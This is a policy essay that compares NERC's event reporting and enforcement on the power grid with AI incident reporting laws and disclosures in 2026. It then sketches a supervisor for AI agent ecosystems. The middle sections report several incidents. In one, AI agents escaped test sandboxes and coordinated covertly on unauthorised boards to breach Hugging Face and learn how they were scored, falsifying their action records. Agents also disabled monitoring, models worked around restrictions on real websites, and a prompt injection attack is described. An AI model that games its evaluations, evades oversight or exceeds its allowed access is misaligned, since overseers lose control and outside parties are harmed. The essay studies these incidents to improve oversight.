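In February 2015 FERC approved two further steps, compliance exceptions and self-logging. A compliance exception is a minimal-risk violation that the Regional Entity records and the company corrects, without a penalty or a formal enforcement case. Under self-logging, a company keeps a list of its own minor violations and submits it at intervals, and the Regional Entity presumes that each entry is a compliance exception. Self-logging is open only to companies whose internal controls the Regional Entity has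 reviewed and found good enough. Most violations that companies now report end as compliance exceptions.

For serious violations, NERC's penalty guidelines allow a lower penalty if the company reported the problem itself, cooperated and corrected it. NERC and the Regional Entities decide how much lower, so a company can't know in advance how much being frank will lower its penalty.

Confidentiality has not lasted as well as leniency. NERC left out the companies' names when it published the "find, fix, track and report" cases about cybersecurity. One entry from April 2013 concerns a Midwestern company that had failed to keep a signed and dated document. Almost nine years later, after a freedom-of-information request, FERC's *Fifty Second Determination Letter* (2022) released the same entry with the company's name added.

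That was an enforcement record rather than an event report. Since 2015, Congress has exempted critical infrastructure information from such requests, so substation diagrams should stay private. An account of poor management contains fewer technical secrets, so a company might need another exemption to withhold it. The prospect of publicity alone may make people more guarded, as in Denmark in the 1990s.

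### When credit makes frankness worthwhile

Suppose that a company has caused a serious disturbance and is deciding how much to explain. If it writes a minimal report, investigators will establish a violation with probability *s*. If it writes a frank one, the probability rises to *f*. The penalty is the same in both cases, except that the company gets a fraction *c* off for its frankness. The frank report has the lower expected penalty if

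f × (1 − c) < s, which means c > 1 − s/f

In this example, *f* is 90%. If the violation is a wrong relay setting, the relay's records may well reveal it, so *s* might be 60%. The company is then better off being frank if the reduction is more than a third. If the violation is that managers routinely skipped a required check, few records will show it, and *s* might be only 20%. The company would then need a reduction of more than 78%.

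The percentages are invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation, possible lawsuits and the benefit of getting the problem fixed. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The less likely the regulator is to discover a violation on its own, the less credit for self-reporting encourages the company to report it. For minor violations the calculation hardly matters, since the penalty is usually zero. The credit is least effective for serious events with hidden organisational causes, from which other companies have the most to learn.

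### How event reports steer audits

A report can have consequences even if it never leads to a case. Each year NERC and the Regional Entities publish a plan that sets the priorities for their audits and other checks. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter November 2025* (2025), their staff evaluated event analyses, NERC's reliability assessments and NERC committee reports to choose the priorities for 2026. These were similar to the 2025 priorities but no longer included incident response.

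This use of event reports probably does little to discourage reporting. If ten companies describe trouble with the same kind of relay, auditors may ask every company about such relays the following year. The ten that reported are no worse off than the rest, and auditors spend their time on a problem known to be real.

Regional Entities decide how closely to monitor each company based partly on its past performance. They can consider the events it has had and what it did with the lessons NERC published. When auditors ask what a company did about a lesson, they give it a reason to prepare an answer, and the answers help show which companies have acted on NERC's advice.

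Auditors may mistake openness for poor performance. Suppose two utilities each have ten minor disturbances in a year, and one reports eight while the other reports two. An auditor who counts reports will spend more time at the first utility, although the second may be hiding more. To avoid this, auditors would have to compare reports with independent measurements or give credit for reports of events below the thresholds.

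The industry also learns from audits. Texas RE publishes questions that its auditors commonly ask, including some about internal controls. It also offers companies a procedure for working out who does what after protective equipment operates incorrectly. Some of the steps come from remedies its staff saw while monitoring compliance. A complete separation would make it harder to share what auditors learn, and would have ruled out the exception FERC made for urgent warnings.

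### In what sense the process is non-punitive

The properties that distinguish one reporting scheme from another give a mixed result for NERC's event analysis:

| Property | NERC's event analysis |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Yes, but companies must still send mandatory notices and hand over data on request |
| Confidential | From the public and competitors, but not from FERC or compliance staff |
| Anonymous | Only in the published lesson |
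| Inadmissible as evidence | No. The analysis can't replace an investigation, but investigators may use the material in it |
| Immune from penalty | No. Minor violations usually bring no penalty, but because they are minor and not because the company reported them |
| Free of blame inside the firm | The company decides |

The process is non-punitive only in the sense that event analysts do not rule on violations or impose fines. It does not meet the stricter definition, because a report can still expose the company to a penalty. NERC's leniency towards small violations probably makes companies less defensive. But this leniency is a policy on penalties, which NERC and FERC apply case by case, and it offers a company little reassurance after a large blackout.

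Whether NERC should go further depends partly on what the public is owed. The people who lost power in Florida and the Southwest had not agreed to accept the risk of someone else's poor planning, and most could not choose another grid. Peer pressure alone had also failed to prevent the 2003 blackout. If an event report gave a company immunity for whatever it disclosed, the companies with the worst failures would gain the most from writing one. I think the case for accountability is stronger for large blackouts.

 

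Accountability doesn't require enforcers to read everything, though. NERC could protect the explanations that employees write for an event analysis, so that investigators could not use them as evidence or as leads. Investigators could still obtain the underlying logs, settings and emails, and question the same employees under their own powers. This would sacrifice some of the efficiency that FERC wanted in 2010, because investigators would have to repeat interviews, and the two sides might argue over where a lead had come from.

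Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would increase candour, so a trial would be better than a general rule. NERC could offer the protection in two or three regions for category 1 events, where little deterrence is at stake, and keep the present arrangement in the other regions. If fear of enforcement is making companies less candid, reports from the trial regions should more often trace an event past the technician's mistake to a missing check or a poor procedure. If the reports look the same in both groups, the companies' complaint of 2009 was probably exaggerated, and FERC lost little candour by sending event material to compliance staff.

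## Incident reporting and investigation for AI agents in 2026

AI agents have no equivalent of NERC, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. During 2026 three of these companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. It is doubtful that any law required these disclosures. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies, their victims and outside researchers. California has since sued OpenAI, so AI developers now worry, as power companies told NERC they did in 2009, that their disclosures may be used against them.

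### What developers have to report

The main laws compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a cybersecurity breach or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | A "critical safety incident": one of three kinds of actual harm, or certain deception by a model | Same definition as California |
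| Deadline | Without undue delay. The code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for the other harms listed above | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

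The code of practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed all of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The four American reporting triggers are narrow. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of them apply only after an injury or something worse, when the authorities would probably know already. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and that the incident show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may be unable to tell whether all three conditions are met until someone has investigated. Even then, its report has to include little more than a date and a short summary.

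Under SB 53, reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary without names. The attorney general seeks penalties, while a separate office receives the reports. In Europe the AI Office both receives reports and seeks penalties, much as NERC does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template includes a statement that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is much weaker than immunity, because the facts in a report can still lead to an investigation, and the Commission can fine a company for leaving facts out.

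### When no single agent does much harm

Triggers based on harm can catch damage spread across many agents, because they set no minimum per agent. If a thousand agents built on one company's model each did $2 million of damage in the same incident, the total would be twice the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic under the state laws. The EU's definition is even more useful because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

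Somebody has to see the total damage, which is difficult when the agents come from different developers. If those thousand agents came from ten developers, each developer would see at most a tenth of the damage and might not know the rest was connected. EOP-004-5 requires the grid's balancing authority to add up losses across plants with different owners, but none of these AI laws assigns anyone that job. The deception trigger is weaker here because it depends on what a model did to its own developer. Agents that deceive nobody and do damage only in combination would not meet it.

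In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. The case exposed another gap, because neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived.

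NERC could have filed such a case under category 0, which has no threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The company had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and put tens of thousands of agents in what it believed were isolated environments. The main outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

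Perhaps 30–40% of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat and discovered other agents doing the same. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

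Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed the breach to its own models on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database. The agents had reached five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought the agents were seeking the test answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

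METR's findings show why assessing agents one at a time can be misleading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also describes a collective rather than a single rogue agent.

Whether OpenAI had to report any of this is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats SB 53 as plainly inapplicable, partly because the law excludes safety evaluations. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deception in question, and this one tested hacking skill. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR found that the agents had put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions,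 which makes the first part of the trigger easier to meet. The third part, a materially greater risk of catastrophe, is still the hardest to show.

In Europe, the argument is about which model was involved. The EU AI Act's reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Küsters thinks the Act's exemption for testing before release probably covers the whole incident. But METR's figures show that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. No regulator or court has said whether that is enough to trigger the reporting duty.

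### What METR could and could not investigate

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It had already set out what a thorough investigation would need, in a proposal that The Decoder summarised. OpenAI provided part of it:

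| What METR wants for a full investigation | What it had in this one |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

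OpenAI was fairly generous with data. It invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps, and METR substantially revised its account each time. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying but isn't confident that it would have. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the original agents.

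The scope is a more serious limit. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, almost all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid it. At OpenAI's request, METR also considered whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

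OpenAI covered those subjects in its own technical report, published the same day (26 August), which METR had not seen in advance. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it promised changes to containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

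The outsiders studied what NERC would call the equipment, and only OpenAI studied its own management, where the causes NERC codes as A4 arise. A power company also writes its own event report, but its Regional Entity and NERC then review all of it, a role nobody had at OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. One of these removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which other developers would want to know to avoid the same result.

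### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's cases look more like accidents. The company disclosed over the summer that its model Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of past records that found four cases, all from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

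Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found more configuration errors, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

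In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police were less forgiving of the two months Anthropic took to discover the tip and tell them.

This is close to what NERC hopes to get from a lesson learned, because the harm was small and the company published both the problem and its correction. AI developers that keep their transcripts also have an advantage over power companies, whose plant recorders soon write over old measurements. When these developers learn about a new kind of failure, they can search the transcripts for earlier examples. Without such a search, four cases in 481 million transcripts would be almost impossible to find.

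But only Anthropic can run that search, and outsiders cannot check how many cases the search missed. Publication is also the only way the lesson can reach other companies. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. No authority had sent developers anything like a Level 2 alert, which would have required each of them to report whether its own tests had the same weakness.

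### Regulators respond

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* sets out the coalition's concerns. California then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

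On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair business practices, mainly misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. The suit does not rely on SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

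OpenAI's spokesman replied that California had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had been open about it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders probably matter more.

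The European Commission has moved more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would be one way to avoid the research exemption. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

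### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have meanwhile given some outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto what the evaluators publish.

OpenAI announced arrangements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mills (2026) noted in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that the announcement came on the day California sued the company. OpenAI explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

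The timing of access may matter as much as its extent. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and began with a selection of transcripts that left out many of the agents involved. Evaluators who already work inside a company can ask for records during an incident, and may notice an incident the company has missed.

They are closer to the nuclear industry's peer reviewers than to a Regional Entity, because they depend on the company's consent and no law obliges the company to follow their advice. Unlike the nuclear reviewers, they publish their reports, so a company that ended the arrangement after a critical one would at least attract attention.

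### Has enforcement discouraged disclosure?

No source shows a developer withholding an incident because of the lawsuit or the European inquiries. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and a withheld incident leaves no public trace. The order of events is weak evidence that legal pressure has not strongly deterred disclosure. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures. Google followed in September, after the attorneys general had made their demands of OpenAI, and Anthropic published its broader account eight days after California announced the subpoena. The evidence is weak because these disclosures all came before the lawsuit, and a subpoena to a competitor is less frightening than being sued.

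There are reasons to expect some effect later. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than those that don't. California's complaint fits that warning, since it cites OpenAI's publications, including the company's disclosure in October that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise against publishing something similar.

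In August, METR's investigators were already worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is the clearest documented effect on candour in the affair, but the cause was METR's dependence on voluntary access. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less need to be tactful.

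The case for enforcement is still strong. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. According to California, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, though it concedes that it had earlier signals. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had voluntarily disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the missing incidents may have been minor, but the public learned of them only because the attorney general could demand an answer.

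## How a supervisor of AI agents could monitor, assess and learn

The AI laws and disclosures of 2026 mostly deal with each developer separately. An agent ecosystem is a group of many AI agents, run by different parties, that interact directly or through shared services. Nobody is responsible for monitoring the whole ecosystem. Researchers have proposed parts of what an ecosystem supervisor, a body with that responsibility, would need. NERC's instruments could be a model for how those parts might fit together.

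### What others have proposed

In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, cyber policy adviser Christopher Covino suggests that Congress let AI developers write and enforce their own safety standards under government oversight, as power companies do through NERC. He thinks this is more likely to become law than a proposal for a new agency, though he expects valid concerns about lax standards and industry capture. He draws on NERC's standard-setting and enforcement but doesn't discuss its event analysis, alerts or lessons learned.

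*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts. The word "cognitive" here doesn't imply a human-like mind.

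They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding an instruction in an email. Public information showed that Copilot's software had not filtered out the instruction and that an attacker could put text where Copilot would read it. It did not show whether the model had mistaken the instruction for the user's own or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Those two errors may need different remedies, and investigators would need Microsoft's logs to tell them apart.

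*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on agents that seem safe separately but fail together. In one experiment it describes, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with fewer safeguards each produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts. Used together, they did so in 43%. Hammond and colleagues suggest identifiers for agents, logs that reveal tampering, and maps of which models and services depend on one another. They expect companies to build infrastructure that makes money, such as communication protocols, and to neglect tools for reporting incidents.

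*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes multi-agent systems by who is able to apply controls. A company that runs all the agents in a system can control them itself. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on common logs, incident reports and monitoring. On the open internet, there is nobody to run most of these controls.

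None of these proposals describes a full cycle from the first notice of an event to a lesson, an alert and a forecast. The design below, including all its thresholds, is an inference from the grid's experience, except where it borrows from a named source.

### An overload with no single culprit

A hypothetical incident shows what the supervisor would have to deal with. Suppose thousands of online shops use the same payment-approval service, which can handle 1,000 requests a second. It normally receives 200 a second from people and 600 from purchasing agents, 60 from each of ten firms. Shops cancel a sale if approval takes more than 10 seconds. An agent whose sale fails retries immediately, up to three times.

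At 09:00 a popular supplier cuts its prices. All the agents that watch for discounts respond, and requests rise to 1,600 a second for 30 seconds. The service puts the excess in a queue that holds 15,000 requests and fills in 25 seconds. A request that joins the full queue waits 15 seconds, so the shop cancels the sale before the approval arrives.

When the rush ends, new requests fall back to 800 a second, well within the service's capacity. But the agents now send each request four times, so the service receives

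4 × 600 + 200 = 2,600 requests a second.

The queue stays full and every approval comes too late. After 20 minutes the service's operator blocks all agents. The queue empties in 19 seconds, and the operator lets the agents back in gradually. By then nearly 240,000 payments by people have failed.

Engineers call this a retry storm. It is a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has gone. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier collection of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. A similar failure occurred during tests for *ContinuityBench* (2026), when 100 requests switched at once to a backup AI provider that allowed 15 a minute. The rejected requests all waited two seconds and returned together, so the backup never recovered. The remedy was to randomise the waiting times.

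In the payment example, no firm could have caused the outage alone. At worst, each one sent 240 requests a second, less than a quarter of what the service could handle. If only one firm's agents had retried, the total would have been 980 a second, and the queue would have emptied slowly. An inspector who tested each firm's agents separately might have approved all ten.

### Registering operators and noticing events

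The supervisor first needs to know whom to contact. Hammond and colleagues want identifiers for agents, but a register that listed only agents would be hard to use. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 human owners. That is about 88 agents per owner, and an owner can create more in minutes.

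A register of operators would be smaller and more stable than a register of agents. Like NERC's, it could list companies by function: developing models, running agents, and running services that many agents depend on. One company could be listed under several functions, and small operators could stay off the register until their agents handled, say, a million transactions a month. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to its operator.

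Event thresholds could cover spread, speed and harm:

| Criterion | Possible threshold | The payment overload |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Agents from three or more operators contribute to the same failure | Ten operators |
| Speed | Agents' requests to a shared service double within a minute and exceed its capacity | They rise from 600 to 1,400 a second almost at once |
| Harm | 10,000 people lose a service for ten minutes, or losses pass $1 million | Nearly 240,000 failed payments in 20 minutes |

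Meeting one criterion would call for a brief report, and meeting two would call for a full analysis. The spread criterion would catch cases in which nobody has yet shown harm, such as agents from several companies using an abandoned website to pass messages.

Each of the ten firms sees only that its own payments are failing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that the signs of an incident may be split among companies. The payment service sees all the traffic, so it should be required to add it up and notify the supervisor within a day. EOP-004-5 gives the balancing authority the same job on the grid.

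Near misses need their own reporting channel. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends channels that take little effort to use and protection for staff who raise concerns. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), under the EU's code of practice the developer decides whether a near miss is important enough to reopen its safety case.

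Like NERC's category 0, this relies on a company noticing that a near miss mattered. American nuclear rules partly avoid this problem by requiring a report whenever certain safety systems activate. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) presents this approach as a model for AI. The equivalent for a shared service would be to report any occasion when it automatically blocked agents from several operators.

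A rise in retries could be another trigger. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows that the retry rate climbs steeply as demand passes capacity, so counting retries over a short period gives a reliable warning. Suppose the payment service's queue had briefly passed 10,000 on three mornings in the month before the outage, and then emptied each time. Few customers would have noticed, but a report on the first morning could have led to the same lesson with far less harm.

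People should also be able to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Keeping the evidence and coding the cause

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators store their agents' complete inputs and outputs by default, with timestamps and the exact model version. The first report could leave out private details, and investigators could ask for the rest. In 2025 Anthropic kept such data for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A supervisor that took two months to open an inquiry would often find the logs gone.

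After the payment outage, the supervisor should therefore send a preservation notice within a day or two to the service, the ten firms and the developers of their models. The notice should cover settings as well as traffic, because a record of a payment would not show whether someone had changed the spending rules beforehand or whether the agent had bypassed a human check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists both among the things a supervisor might need to know about an agent's payment.

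Reid and colleagues propose that each company cryptographically sign its own part of a shared log. The signature commits the company to that record and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prevent the company from signing a false record. The companies' clocks would also have to agree closely, because the retries in this incident come only 10 seconds apart.

The three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues use are a good start for cause codes, but they describe one agent at a time. In their scheme, an unavailable tool is a contextual factor. If all ten firms investigated their own agents, they might send in ten reports that correctly blamed an unavailable payment service. Nobody would have reported that the agents had made it unavailable. The supervisor needs a separate code for interaction:

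| Code | Meaning | Finding in the payment overload |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A fault in one operator's agents | The agents retry at once, without a random delay |
| Interaction | Behaviour that does harm only when several operators' agents do it | Ten firms' agents respond to the same discount and then retry together |
| Shared service | A fault in something many agents depend on | The queue accepts requests that the service can't answer in time |
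| Organisation | A missing check or poor decision at a company | One firm had removed its limit on retries, and the service had never tested what would happen if agents retried together |

The interaction code applies when a failure would not have happened if only one operator's agents had behaved that way, as is the case here. Analysts would have to use the code carefully, because if everybody caused the outage together, each company can say that the others should change. An interaction finding should therefore always list who could have prevented the outage, which in this case includes the payment service and most of the firms.

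### Lessons and alerts

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, has an entry on retry storms that gives the mechanism, the evidence, a remedy and a small program that reproduces the failure. A supervisor could publish its lessons in this form. Although a power company can't safely recreate a blackout to test its relays, a firm could run such a program against a copy of its agents the day a lesson was published.

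The lesson from the payment outage would be to limit retries, vary the delay before them, and turn away requests that will take too long. If each firm had capped retries at 10% of new requests, the service would have received 860 requests a second after the rush. A full queue would have shrunk enough within about 36 seconds for approvals to arrive on time again.

Software engineers would already know this. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* lists several widely used programs that limit retries, and Google guidance that recommends doing so. The ten firms could have read that advice before they deployed their agents, so another published lesson would probably reach mainly the companies that were already careful.

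The supervisor could do more with an alert that requires a response. It could ask every registered operator whether its agents limit retries, and require a test result within two weeks. A test result is better evidence than a statement about procedures, which is mostly what NERC gets from its alerts. The alert should also go to whoever can change the agents' behaviour, which NERC's alerts on data centres do not. If most of the ten firms use the same agent software, its maker could correct the default for those firms in one update.

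If the replies showed that many operators had done nothing, the supervisor could propose a binding limit. It could issue a temporary standard to avoid the years of delay seen with solar plants. The standard would lapse after a year unless the supervisor renewed it, so that it would not stay in force longer than needed.

### Forecasts and yearly indicators

Sidhu and colleagues describe AI incident forecasting as undeveloped, although forecasting is established in aviation and epidemiology. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, suggests that a financial supervisor could track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or hours, how closely their actions correlate, and early signs of stress. It also calls for research into the level at which agent activity becomes a risk to the whole system.

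For the payment service, that level is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the number of new requests a second from agents, *p* the number from people, *r* the limit on retries as a share of the agents' new requests, and *C* the service's capacity. The service can recover from an overload without help only if

a × (1 + r) + p < C

With today's traffic and a 10% limit on retries, the left side is 860 and the service is safe. It stops being safe when agents send about 727 new requests a second, 21% more than now, although it could still handle that traffic if agents sent each request only once. If agents' traffic grew by 5% a month, it would reach that rate in about four months.

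Annual assessments would be too slow, so the supervisor should publish them at least quarterly for the most important services. It should also test each service under stress, for example with a discount that attracts every purchasing agent at once, or an update to a popular model that makes agents retry more often. The resulting forecasts would be easier to check than NERC's risk labels because engineers could replay the scenario on a copy of the service. They would still have to guess how agents would behave in conditions nobody had recorded.

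A yearly report would need a denominator for its incident rate, and the number of agents is a bad one. If a firm split the same work among a thousand agents instead of ten, its incidents per agent would fall by 99% with no improvement in safety. The number of completed transactions is a better denominator for most purposes.

Outages from overloads are best measured as a share of the surges that the services faced. Suppose the services recorded 40 surges in one year, 8 of which caused outages, and 100 in the next, 12 of which caused outages. Outages rose by half, but the share of surges that caused one fell from 20% to 12%. NERC lacks this kind of figure for data centres.

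The supervisor would also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the same failure may recur or affect many deployments of one model. Any reasonable rule would work if applied consistently. For example, the supervisor could count repeated failures as one incident until the service has run normally for an hour.

### Who may read the explanations

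Suppose an engineer at one of the ten firms knows why it removed its limit on retries. A month earlier, her manager had noticed that a competitor's agents were getting more of the discounted goods. The software's history shows that the limit disappeared but not the reason, and other firms under the same commercial pressure would benefit from knowing it. Whether she tells the analysts may depend on who else will read her answer:

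| Rule | What enforcement staff receive | Likely effect on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything, with information flowing in both directions | Her firm's lawyer tells her to say as little as possible |
| One-way, as FERC told NERC in 2010 | Everything the analysts collect, with little coming back | Much the same, since her answer still reaches enforcement staff |
| Walled off with exceptions | Logs, settings and published findings, but not what people told the analysts | She can explain the decision with less fear of a fine |

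The open rule is faster because analysts and enforcement staff could work from the same file without arguing over access. That speed would matter if the agents were still causing harm. The one-way rule protects the investigation but does not encourage candour.

Several sources favour some separation between incident reporting and enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. India's AI guidelines plan a national incident database where reports carry no threat of penalty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that aviation's reporting schemes encourage reports by offering limited immunity from enforcement. None of these sources measures how much more an AI company would disclose under such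 protections.

The public may reasonably want a firm punished if it risked other people's payments to win a few bargains. A wall need not prevent that, because enforcement staff could still gather their own evidence. The wall should have exceptions for crimes, false or destroyed records, and any continuing danger. It would also hinder enforcement staff less than it would on the grid, because agents can leave much fuller records than relays do.

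Walling off explanations, with these exceptions, is therefore the best of the three rules for most events, though the evidence for it comes from pilots. A supervisor could test it on events that meet only one threshold before applying it to serious ones.

Enforcement staff should be able to use an agent's written reasoning as a lead, but should have to prove a violation from what the agent did. Many agents produce a chain of thought, a running text in which they plan their next step. Because it exists before anyone asks for it, enforcement staff would expect to read it as they would a log. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. If fines depended on chains of thought, developers would have a reason to train their models to produce innocent-looking ones.

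### Where the comparison with the grid breaks down

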